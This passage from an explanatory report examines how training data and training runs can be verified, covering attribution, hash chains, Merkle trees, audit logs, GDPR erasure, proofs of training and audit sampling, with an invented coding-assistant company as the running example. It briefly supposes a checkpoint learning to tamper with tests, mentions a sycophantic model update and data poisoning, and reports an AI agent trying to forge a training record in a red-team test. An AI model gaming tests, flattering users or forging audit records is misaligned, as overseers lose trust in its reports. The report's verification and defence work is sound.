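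Estimates of how much a block of training text influenced a model get worse over longer stretches of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and arithmetic, estimated the influence of each block, and checked the estimates by retraining without some of the blocks. They scored the estimates on a scale where 1 means the effects were ranked in the right order and 0 means the ranking was no better than chance.

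| Stretch of training | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole run, 86 million parameters | 0.17–0.22 |
| Windows of 100 steps, 152 million parameters | 0.86–0.99 |

The rankings of individual blocks also had almost no correlation with the original ranking when the random seed, batch size or optimizer changed. Patterns for whole kinds of data did carry over to other runs. When the researchers removed all worked examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random.

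This suggests that attribution might work for the invented company within a single cycle of 100 steps, but not over a month of cycles. That is a guess, because Lee and colleagues' models were thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones and weren't trained with rewards.

The choice of attribution method can also affect which training examples an investigator blames for a response. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, general measures of similar meaning, or shared words. Methods of different kinds agreed little on how to rank the training data. *DataDignity* (2026) warns that a document much like a model's answer may not be the one that supplied the fact. Its best method placed the correct document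 among the top ten results 52.2% of the time on average, up from 37.3%.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation. An investigator can use attribution to decide what to test, then retrain without the suspected examples. If attribution suggested that examples with edits to test files had taught checkpoint 412 to tamper with tests, the invented company could use the manifest to repeat R1 without those examples and see whether the tampering stopped.

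## Making the records hard to alter

Someone with access to a company's database can change a lineage record long after the training run it describes. An engineer might correct a mistake without leaving a note, or a manager might edit a record to make a reward look more sensible after users complain. Access controls limit who can make these changes. Hashes can make the changes detectable if someone outside the company holds a copy of the original hash.

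### Hash chains

A hash chain is a log in which each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the content of entry *n*, ‖ means joining the two pieces, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes. These four entries describe the rejected edit from the invented coding assistant. The hashes are also invented, and shortened to four characters.

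| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User rejected the edit | Fixed starting value | 5be1 |
| 2 | Reward rule 17 gave −0.25 | 5be1 | c092 |
| 3 | Sampling rule 4 kept the example | c092 | 7f4d |
| 4 | Run R1 used the example in step 37 | 7f4d | e63a |

If someone changes the reward in entry 2 to +0.75, anyone who recalculates that entry's hash will get 18b7 instead of the recorded c092. If they replace the recorded hash with 18b7, it no longer matches the "previous hash" in entry 3. Correcting that field changes entry 3's own hash, which breaks the link to entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

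This catches a careless culprit, but a careful one can recalculate every later hash, which takes a computer a few seconds for a million short entries. The new chain is then fully consistent. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. Without entry 4, the first three still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that a fourth existed. To detect either change, an investigator needs to compare the chain with an earlier copy of its last hash, obtained from someone the culprit couldn't influence.

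### Merkle trees

Checking one record in a chain is slow, because the checker has to work through every entry from that record to the last one. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much quicker. With eight records, it works as follows.

1. Hash each record, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four.
3. Repeat to get two, then one. The last hash is called the root.

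To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the company supplies the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The checker hashes record 3, joins the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If anyone has altered record 3, the two won't match.

Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. The invented company creates 1,000,000 records per cycle, one for each candidate example, and a tree with 20 levels of pairing can hold 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Proving that a record is included takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The user who rejected the edit could check that the tree contains a record with a reward of −0.25 without seeing the other 999,999 records.

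The company can use both structures together by building one tree per cycle and adding its root to a hash chain as a single entry, alongside entries for events such as a filter change.

### Lodging the root with an outsider

If the company keeps the only copy of the root, it can alter a record, rebuild the tree and produce new proofs that all work. To prevent this, it has to give a copy of the root to someone else, such as an auditor or a regulator, or publish it in a public timestamping log, which records when it received each hash. The root then commits the company to the records as they stood on that date, without revealing them. At 1,752 cycles a year, a year's roots take up about 56 kilobytes.

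The company can still rewrite any record not yet covered by a lodged root, so it should lodge roots often. OpenAI needed about three days after it began rolling out its sycophantic update to see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. A company that lodged a root once a month could probably rewrite its records of such an episode before the next root was due. Lodging a root every five hours would leave very little time to do this.

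The outsider should also accept exactly one numbered root for each cycle. Otherwise the company could submit two, one for the real records and one for a flattering version, and decide later which to show. A public log has an advantage over a private auditor because everyone can see the same list of roots.

### An audit trail for language models

The most detailed design for such a log, published by Ojewale and colleagues in January 2026, has three layers, called capture, store and use.

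In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to training and deployment software report events, such as a saved checkpoint or a changed setting, as they happen. Approvals and waivers go into the same log, so a reader can see whether an approval came before or after the release.

The store layer keeps the events in an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change old ones. All events share a core set of fields. The entry for the batch behind checkpoint 412 might look like this.

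| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | 88214 |
| Time | Tuesday 12:40 |
| System | Training pipeline |
| Actor | Batch script, version 12 |
| Event type | Dataset registered |
| Model | Checkpoint 411 |
| Dataset | Batch for run R1 |
| Deployment | None |
| Details | 1,000,000 candidates, 200,000 admitted, Merkle root of all records |
| Previous hash and own hash | 91d0, 3ac7 |
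| Signature (optional) | Signed with the pipeline's key |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. It adds evidence of who wrote an entry, which a hash can't provide. The core fields identify datasets and models but not single examples. The batch's Merkle root covers those examples, and it can go in the dataset's entry because the design already allows a hash of the dataset's contents there.

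The use layer is for auditors. They can recalculate the chain, filter it to follow one model over time, and export part of it as evidence. The log can also record each export to keep a history of who looked at what. An industry or regulator could add rules to the core fields, such as requiring an earlier approval for every completed deployment.

Several organisations may contribute to one model without wanting to share their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each publish signed pointers to its log entries. A pointer gives an entry's location and number, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version and the hash of its weights. Kimi's developer, for example, could publish a pointer to its release entry for Kimi K2.5. An auditor could then check that Cursor's log records the same hash for Composer 2's starting weights, without seeing Kimi's training data.

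The researchers also released a prototype as an open-source Python library. It attaches to Hugging Face's training software with a few lines of code, and a separate command prompts users to enter the owner of an approval or waiver and the reasons for it. All the records go into one text file with a SHA-256 hash chain. A checking function recalculates the hashes and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

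The paper claims too much for the prototype as described when it says that an auditor who does this can confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the log. The prototype doesn't store its hashes anywhere outside the system, so the checking function would accept a shortened file or one whose hashes someone had recalculated. The paper mentions outside timestamping as an option for the full design.

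The prototype shows that such a log is feasible, but the researchers didn't test it at production scale. They call it a "representative subset" of their design and expect the overhead to be modest, but they report no measurements of speed or storage. The invented assistant would produce 144 million example records in 30 days, from many servers at once. In a single chain, each entry has to wait for the previous entry's hash, which could cause queues, and the paper leaves the coordination of many writers to future work. (A Merkle tree avoids some of this problem because servers can hash their records separately and combine the results later.)

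Similar work has the same weakness. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical tools for responsible AI, including audit logs and provenance records. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic production settings.

### Government advice

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK jointly issued *AI Data Security*, which recommends a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes to the data. The main concern is poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data to change how a model behaves. A ledger can help investigators find where the bad data came from.

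The agencies want organisations to protect user feedback to the same standard as other training data, including purchased or downloaded datasets, and to use signatures on datasets for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and the database should store it as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database. Users of the invented assistant would then stay on checkpoint 411 while engineers looked for the change, which is acceptable if failures are rare.

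The agencies hope that a signed ledger will prevent any single party from manipulating data undetected. But a company that controls both the database and the signing keys could rewrite an entry and sign it again. The guidance encourages organisations to use trusted certificate authorities, which vouch for who owns a key but don't hold a copy of the log. The company would still need to deposit its root hashes with an outside party so that a rewritten entry could be detected.

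The guidance also acknowledges that an organisation may need to delete older material from an append-only database, but doesn't explain how to do so without breaking the log.

### Erasing part of a permanent log

The user who rejected the edit was in Germany and withdrew consent on Friday. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relied on consent to store personal data must delete or anonymize the data when the person withdraws that consent. But if the transcript is itself an entry in a hash chain, deleting it makes the entry's hash impossible to recalculate, and a checking function like the prototype's will report a fault.

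The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has considered this conflict for blockchains. These are hash-linked logs that several parties usually copy and maintain together. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) only partly cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the invented company would, but the board says that their protective measures could be useful for any blockchain holding personal data. The board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law, and in its report on the public consultation (EDPB, 2026) it rejected the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR.

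A company can design its log so that it can erase content later without breaking the chain. The main options leave different evidence behind.

| What the log holds | What the company deletes | What is left | What an auditor can still establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted content | The decryption key | Unreadable text | An entry of about this length existed by the date of the commitment |
| A salted hash, with the content stored elsewhere | The content and the salt | A 32-byte hash | An entry existed by that date |
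| A random reference code, with the content stored elsewhere | The content | A code that leads nowhere | The company logged something under that code by that date |

Destroying the key works for one user only if that user's data has its own key. Anyone who copied the log still has the encrypted text, and the EDPB warns that it may become readable if someone breaks the encryption or obtained the key before the company destroyed it. The board also treats encrypted personal data as personal data.

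To make a **salted hash**, the company adds a long random value, the salt, to the content before hashing it. Without a salt, an outsider could test guesses about the content, as with a hashed email address. This would be easy if the outsider knew everything in the record except the permission setting, which has only two likely values. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype stores hashes of users' requests, and their paper doesn't mention salting them, so a short or common request might be easy to guess. Once the company has deleted both the content and the salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to the user, unless the salt has leaked or the hash function fails.

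A reference code reveals the least, but it is weak evidence even before deletion, because if the log holds only the code, the company can replace the content behind it without invalidating the chain. Storing a salted hash of the content next to the code makes such a replacement detectable.

The EDPB also describes a stronger kind of cryptographic commitment, called "perfectly hiding". Once the company deletes the original data and the secret value needed to check it, nobody can recover or recognise the data from the commitment. The board's advice on hashes is hard to reconcile. It lists salted hashes among the useful measures, but later says that storing hashed personal data on a blockchain isn't advisable because erasure is so difficult. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the guidelines for not clarifying when hashing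 or encryption makes data effectively anonymous. In its consultation report, the EDPB declined to recognise any particular cryptographic method as fully compliant.

For the invented company, the most cautious choice is probably to keep the records and their salted hashes in-house and publish only the roots. It could then erase the rejected edit's record and salt on Friday but keep the hash, which the neighbouring record's proof depends on, so all the other proofs would still work. But nobody could later prove to an auditor what reward the edit had received.

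The company could preserve more evidence by splitting each record into a personal part and a technical part, with a separate salted hash for each. After a withdrawal, it would delete the session code, region and permission setting but keep the reward and the rule versions. This works only if the technical part is anonymous, and an exact time or a rare programming language might be enough to identify the user.

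Each deletion should have its own log entry, with a date and a reason, so that auditors can tell it from tampering. A dishonest company could still destroy embarrassing records and give "user request" as the reason, but an auditor could at least compare the number of deletions with the number of requests the company had received.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain with an outside commitment shows that entries haven't changed since the company committed to them, but not that they were true to begin with or that the company recorded everything that happened.

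A bug that assigned each reward to the next example in a batch would put up to 200,000 false rewards into the log, and every hash would still be correct. The hash chain would make the error harder to fix, because engineers would have to add corrections as new entries and make sure that anyone reading the old entries also found the corrections. Similarly, if the company deliberately had its software write "training allowed" for a user who refused, the Merkle proof for that record would still be valid.

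A timestamping log also doesn't confirm the time recorded in each entry. If the log received the root at 14:10 on Tuesday, the records existed by then. But the 09:14 time on the entry for the rejected edit comes from the company's own clock, and the company could have written the entry at 14:00.

Omissions are harder to notice because a missing record leaves nothing to check. Suppose 400 sessions from users who had refused to let their data be used for training entered the batch, and the company left their records out before it built the tree. The proofs for the remaining records would still work, but they can't show that the tree is complete. Numbering the records would reveal a gap only if the company numbered the missing sessions before removing them. An auditor has to look for omissions in other ways, such as comparing the log with sources the company didn't write.

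The log could also record the sessions accurately and completely but misstate which data was used for training. The company might deposit a root for one set of 200,000 examples and train checkpoint 412 on another. To detect this, a checker needs commitments tied to the training steps that can be compared with the weights the run produced.

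## Checking the records against the training run

Hashes can't show whether a training manifest describes the run that produced the model. The invented company could lodge a root for run R1's 200,000 examples but also train checkpoint 412 on 5,000 sessions from users who refused. To find the extra sessions, an auditor would need a way to connect the manifest to the weights.

The most direct way to check the records is to repeat the whole training run and compare the results, but this takes as much computing power as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that checked every developer this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check only a small part of a run, or to have the developer prove that the run matched the records.

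### Training transcripts

Proof of training data is a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The idea comes from two 2023 papers. One of them, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), proposed a way for governments to enforce rules on very large training runs. The developer keeps a training transcript consisting of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate checkpoints. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each saved copy. The two sides then check whether the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights.

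The firmware saves its copies whether or not the developer keeps records, so a copy with no transcript would reveal a run the developer left out. But the design needs security features that many chips sold by 2023 lacked, and Shavit says it doesn't apply to small-scale training. A single five-hour update to an existing model might be too small to be detected.

Choi and colleagues named the problem and defined it precisely. With high probability, a valid protocol accepts an honest developer and rejects a false dataset, even if the developer spends more computation on the forgery than on the original training. They offered a set of practical tests but didn't claim to meet this standard.

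One of their tools stops a developer from inventing a dataset afterwards. Without it, someone who had finished training could claim starting weights very close to the final ones, or arrange innocent examples so that each step moved the weights in a convenient direction. The developer therefore has to calculate the run's random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the examples, r is a short random number the developer picks, and H is a hash function. The seed *s* determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later changes one character of one example, the seed changes, and the new order won't match the checkpoints from the real run.

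To check that the checkpoints match the order, Choi and colleagues use a quirk of training, which is that models briefly overfit to the text they have just seen. They measure how well a checkpoint *W* has memorized an example *d*:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Suppose unseen text has an average loss of 3.2. If an example's loss is 3.3 just before the model trains on it and 3.0 just after, its memorization rises from −0.1 to 0.2. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, the average memorization of each block of data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then faded.

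A verifier could run these checks on a 1% sample of the examples, using about 1.3% as much compute as training. The memorization test exposed transcripts in which the researchers had joined two separate runs, made up checkpoints by averaging real ones, or listed data that the model had not been trained on.

A memorization test can't detect extra data, because the verifier can't measure memorization of examples it has never seen. Repeating part of the training would reveal the extra data, but only if the verifier picks a part that used it. Choi and colleagues concede that a developer could add a modest amount of data in a few places and escape detection. They also expect any efficient method to miss a list that is wrong about only a few examples. Their verifier also needs the developer's data, weights and code, which few companies would readily hand over.

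### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) deal with added data by recording every step and repeating a random few during the run.

1. Before the step, the software records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. The trainer carries out the step, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The software calculates a random number from a hash of these records. In the published tests, this number selects about one step in 100 for replay.
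4. If it selects the step, the software restores the old weights and optimizer state, repeats the step with the declared program and data, and compares the results.
5. The software signs the record and adds it to a hash chain.

The verifier later checks that each step began with the fingerprints that the previous step ended with. The steps that the software will replay are selected after the trainer has committed to the result, so the trainer can't behave honestly on only those steps.

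The weight fingerprint has to be quick, because the software calculates it at every step. The software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random matrix that shrinks it, then hashes the result. In a tiny version, a row of three weights, 5, 2 and 4, shrinks to a single number:

(1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 3 ≈ 5.67

Changing any single weight changes this number. Someone trying to hide a change must therefore alter at least two weights, for example by raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1. A real fingerprint has more numbers per row, so a hidden change must alter more weights, which makes it easier to find in a replay.

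The software stores a hash of the whole data batch and a hash of every short stretch of tokens in it (32 tokens in the paper's code example). In an inclusion query, a verifier checks whether the run used a piece of text by hashing it in the same way and looking for a match. In an exclusion query, the verifier confirms that the run didn't use the text. Exclusion is harder to prove, because a missing hash is evidence only if the record covers every update.

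Both queries match only exact wording. A user who refused training could learn that no 32-token stretch of their conversation went into R1, but the query would miss a paraphrase or summary of it. To find those, the company would still need pointers from each derived example to its sources.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying about 1% of updates. At 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma swapped, added and removed training sequences at evenly spaced points in the run. The system caught almost every attack big enough to count as meaningful poisoning. Choi and colleagues' method had lower detection rates and couldn't reliably detect added data.

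The researchers also tried to defeat their own fingerprint by training a 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour on chosen text while keeping its fingerprint the same. Comparing fingerprints still exposed every altered model they reported. In a less formal test, an AI agent running on Kimi K3 spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed.

These results rest on some strong assumptions, most importantly that the trainer can't forge the output of the attestation program, which creates the signatures on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma protect this program by disguising its code, but they don't claim the disguise is completely secure, and they had no full professional security audit. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the disguise, but it would be slower.

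The verifier also needs the starting weights, and has to assume that the trainer hasn't hidden undeclared training in them. Checkpoint 412 started from checkpoint 411, so a certificate for R1 is of limited use unless the earlier runs, back to the base model, have certificates too. For a product like Composer 2, another company trained the base model.

The design also tries to block two other ways to cheat. A trainer could hide data inside the training program, so the software measures the program's size. A trainer could also keep restarting a dishonest run until the replays happened to miss the false steps, so the verifier allows one attempt per run and treats an abandoned attempt as a failure. The design has not yet been tested against a company determined to cheat, or on a model the size of Kimi K2.5, which is about 500 times larger than the biggest one in the tests.

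### How much random replay can catch

Suppose *k* updates in a run are false, and the software replays each update with probability *p*. One false update escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the selections are independent, all *k* escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False updates | Chance of detection, replaying 1% | Chance of detection, replaying 10% |
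|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 299 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. This helps when verifying a very long run, in which 299 false updates may be a tiny fraction of the total, but it is a problem for short runs like R1, which has only 100 steps. At a 1% replay rate, the software would replay one step on average, and would replay none in more than a third of such runs. If the company cheated in one step of every run for 30 days, or 144 runs, the chance of catching it at least once would be 76%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false step in R1, the software would have to replay 95% of the steps.

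Even a few false updates can matter because of data poisoning. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*. As its title implies, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples however large the training set is, so the poisoned share shrinks as the set grows. Choi and colleagues designed their tests to find large shares of false data, so the tests would probably miss a small poisoned share.

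Replay is better suited to this problem because it repeats the calculation exactly, and one undeclared example in a batch of 2,000 is normally enough to change the result. But the chance of detection depends on how the attacker spreads the examples. Replaying 1% of updates has an 87% chance of catching the attack if 200 poisoned examples are in 200 separate updates, but a 1% chance if they are all in one update. Poison that concentrated may not work as well, though.

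The formula also assumes that replaying a false update always exposes it. Liu and Sharma's worst-case proof gives a weaker guarantee. On replay, their software compares the whole optimizer state and the fingerprint of the weights, but only one individual weight. If a trainer carries out an honest step, then changes one in every 1,000 weights without changing the fingerprint, a replay will find this only if the weight it compares is one of those that changed. With 1% of updates replayed, the chance of catching the false update falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The researchers' attacks on the fingerprint suggest that such a change is hard to make useful, but their proof doesn't rule it out.

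Replay also exposes only poisoned data that the manifest omits. In a deployed product, the attacker may be a user who deliberately approves bad answers. If the company didn't notice, it would honestly list those sessions in the manifest, and every replay would match.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training, in which a developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about the model or the data. A company could give an auditor such a proof about R1 without handing over any conversations or weights. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), these proofs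 usually do reveal the training procedure, because the program that checks them contains it.

A proof is quick to check but very slow to produce. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma report that it takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is too slow for large models that need many thousands of updates. A later system, VeriLoRA, avoids much of the work by training only a small LoRA addition, and takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters.

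Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by around 500,000. At that rate, an hour of training would take 57 years. They argue that the problem lies in how existing systems work. One difficulty is that the proofs use exact arithmetic, while AI chips round their results at every stage. Existing systems therefore convert the model to a different kind of arithmetic and prove a calculation that the chips didn't perform.

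Their proposed system would prove the chips' actual calculation, but only for parts that an auditor picks:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results. A separate device, ideally one that the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between machines, which gives independent evidence of the computation.
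3. The auditor picks a step. The developer repeats it on ordinary chips and produces a proof for a random sample of the numbers involved.

The same sampling formula applies here. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses them all with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. If a smaller share is wrong, the sample is more likely to miss them all.

The researchers estimate that this system would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the developer would have to make the chips' calculations exactly repeatable. They haven't built the full system, but they think a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months, or by the middle of 2029. Their paper presents a design, cost estimates and a list of 13 unsolved problems, although its title says that verification "is possible".

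One of these problems could force a redesign. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, for a million or more parameters. (This must refer to proofs of the chips' actual arithmetic, since zkDL, according to the same paper, handles networks with tens of millions.) The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It would have to cover both to work for Composer, which learns from rewards and is built on a mixture-of-experts model from the Kimi K2 family.

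Other researchers are more cautious. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" until they mature. Its first choice is to check random samples of the developer's committed records on computers cut off from any network. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said proofs of training still needed research and development.

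### Proving that a run followed a data policy

An auditor may care more about whether the company kept a promise, such as never training on sessions from users who refused permission, than about the exact list of examples. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would prove this kind of claim. Before training, the company builds a Merkle tree in which each leaf is a hash of one example together with its source, licence and processing history. It also commits to a written policy, including a maximum number of examples of each type. For every training step, the company then proves in zero knowledge that the batch came from the tree, that it calculated the update correctly, and that the running totals are still within the limits.

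The policy check is a sum:

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks which examples step *t* used, M sorts the examples into types, and γ holds the limit for each type. For the invented company, one type could be "user refused training", with a limit of zero. The auditor would learn that the total for that type stayed at zero without learning which examples the company picked.

Akgül and colleagues report that each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, while checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. Their preprint needs independent confirmation because the researchers made the measurements themselves and the text includes unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. Even if the figures are right, the proofs would be hard to fit into a fast loop. R1 uses a billion tokens. If each proved step covers 2,048 tokens, the proofs would take at least 95 days on one machine, so finishing within a five-hour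 cycle would require more than 450 machines in parallel.

The system also trains only a LoRA adapter on a public model, whereas Cursor's loop for Composer updates every weight of a private one. Akgül and colleagues suggest extending the system to preference pairs and to small parts of the full weights.

Proofs can cover other promises about training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a company used differentially private training, meaning that at each step it limited how far any single example could move the weights and then added random noise. This could reassure a user whose session had entered training by mistake, because its effect would be bounded even if nobody found the session.

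### Membership inference from outside

Someone without access to these records might try to work out from the model itself whether it was trained on a particular text. This is called membership inference. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text. If the loss is unusually low, the model may have been trained on it.

A low loss is weak evidence that a model trained on a particular text, because it can have other explanations. A model can easily predict a common error message, or a passage that resembles thousands of others, without having trained on that copy. To tell the difference, the tester would need to compare the loss with that of a model trained without the text, and usually has no such model. Akgül and colleagues cite earlier research on these limits and say that membership inference can't reliably confirm or rule out the use of a specific record, especially for large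 models.

Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when it is used to find something rare. The invented company receives 300,000 sessions per cycle from users who refused training. Suppose 100 of those sessions get into training by mistake, and a test flags 80% of the sessions the model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. The test would flag 80 of the leaked sessions and 14,995 others. A user who complained because their session was flagged would have about a 0.5% chance of being right.

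Usage-derived examples are harder still to check. The assistant wrote much of the text in each session, so its loss on that text was probably low even before the company trained it on the session. When the company trained checkpoint 412 on the rejected edit, the negative reward would tend to raise the model's loss on that edit. Someone using a simple test would take the increase as evidence that the company hadn't used the edit.

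Choi and colleagues' memorization test relies on the same kind of signal, but their verifier has much better information. The verifier has the checkpoints from before and after each block of data, knows the claimed order, and can average over many examples. An outsider usually has one finished model and one conversation, and often can't measure the loss because the company's product returns only text.

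### Rewards from real users

In reinforcement learning on product use, the verifier has to know both the text and the rewards that went into an update. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't have the data in advance and so can't calculate the seed from it. But they describe a variant for data that arrives in batches, with a new seed for each batch. A company that collects a full batch of feedback before each training run might be able to use this variant. The memorization test would need changes, since negative rewards push the loss up instead of down.

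Training Witnesses fits better because it can work with any update program whose inputs the trainer declares. Liu and Sharma tested it on pretraining, so it is still untested with rewards. The invented company would have to include each example's reward with its text in the committed batch. A replay of step 37 could then confirm that the rejected edit entered the update with a reward of −0.25.

Even a perfect replay wouldn't show that −0.25 was the right reward, because it would repeat any error already in the committed batch. Replay also starts after the examples are admitted, so it can confirm that the run used these 200,000 examples, but not that the company applied its filters properly to the other 800,000.

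The company could prove some of these earlier calculations separately. Scoring a response with a learned reward model is ordinary inference, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that prove a committed model produced a given output from a given input. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a verifiable reward-model service for training language models. A simple rule, such as −0.25 for a click on "reject", should take much less computation to prove than a large model's score. The company would have to commit to the rule and the recorded click, then prove that the reward follows from them.

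These proofs cannot establish that a user clicked anything. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for oracles, which are systems that prove where a program fetched its data. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. A company could likewise prove that a rejection came from its own event database, even if a test script rather than a user had created the whole session.

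Consent checks have the same weakness. The policy proof in Akgül and colleagues' system would check only the labels, so a session wrongly labelled "allowed" would pass.

The company could make false events harder to create by having the editor sign each click, and each change to the privacy setting, with a key that stays on the user's computer. The company then couldn't change Tuesday's rejection to an acceptance on its servers without invalidating the signature. But a dishonest company could still invent a user, generate a key for them, and sign as many clicks as it liked.

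## What an outside auditor can verify

Replaying a training step can show that a run used the batch the company committed to, but that batch may contain invented clicks or false permissions. An auditor can find these only by comparing the records with evidence from outside the training system. Financial auditors have the same problem with a company's accounts, and they use two tests, one that checks the records against outside evidence and one that starts from the evidence and checks that the records include it.

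Vouching checks a record against its source. The auditor picks a sale from the ledger and looks for the customer's order and the delivery note. If neither exists, someone may have invented the sale. Tracing works in the opposite direction, from source to record. The auditor picks a delivery note from the warehouse and looks for the sale in the ledger. If it isn't there, the ledger is incomplete. An auditor needs both tests, because a sample drawn from the ledger can't include a sale missing from it.

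### Vouching for run R1

Suppose an auditor checks run R1, in which the invented company trained checkpoint 412 on 200,000 examples. She picks 299 examples at random from the manifest. The company lodged the root of its records on Tuesday, before she picked them, so it can't alter their records for her visit.

One of them is the rejected edit. She checks it as follows.

1. She recalculates the hashes from the record up to the lodged root. They match, so nobody has changed the record since Tuesday afternoon.
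2. She opens the stored transcript and compares its hash with the one in the record.
3. She finds the "reject" click, at 09:14, in the editor's event database.
4. She looks up the user's setting in the accounts system, which shows that it allowed training at 09:12 and 09:14.
5. She confirms in the deployment log that checkpoint 411 was serving German users at the time.
6. She runs the stored password filter and reward rule on the session and gets the same results.

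The fifth check is easy to forget because the deployment log isn't part of the training system. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators first have to find out which version of the model that customer used, with which settings, and who had approved it.

All of this evidence belongs to the company, which makes vouching weaker here than in finance, where an auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance. The auditor could ask users to confirm their settings, but few people will remember what a setting was at a particular time. It helps if different teams run the accounts system and the training pipeline, because someone who wanted to fake a permission would then have to change the record in both systems.

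The number 299 comes from the same formula as random replay. If all 299 records are correct, the auditor can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If one is false, she can only rule out a rate above about 1.6%. To rule out 1% again, she would have to check 473 records in total and find no other false one.

An error rate of 1% would still mean 2,000 false examples in R1. To rule out 200 false examples, the auditor would need to check nearly 3,000 records and find no errors. If only one example were false, she would have to check 190,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

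An auditor will come across records whose source transcript the company erased because the user withdrew permission. The safest course is to report these records separately. She shouldn't count them as clean or let the company replace them with others, because some of the erasures may not be genuine.

### Tracing test sessions

To trace data, the auditor needs a record that the company didn't write. She can create one by opening test accounts and using the assistant as a customer would, with training allowed in some accounts and switched off in others. In each session she includes a nonsense function name, such as "brindle_ox_4471", and notes what she did and when.

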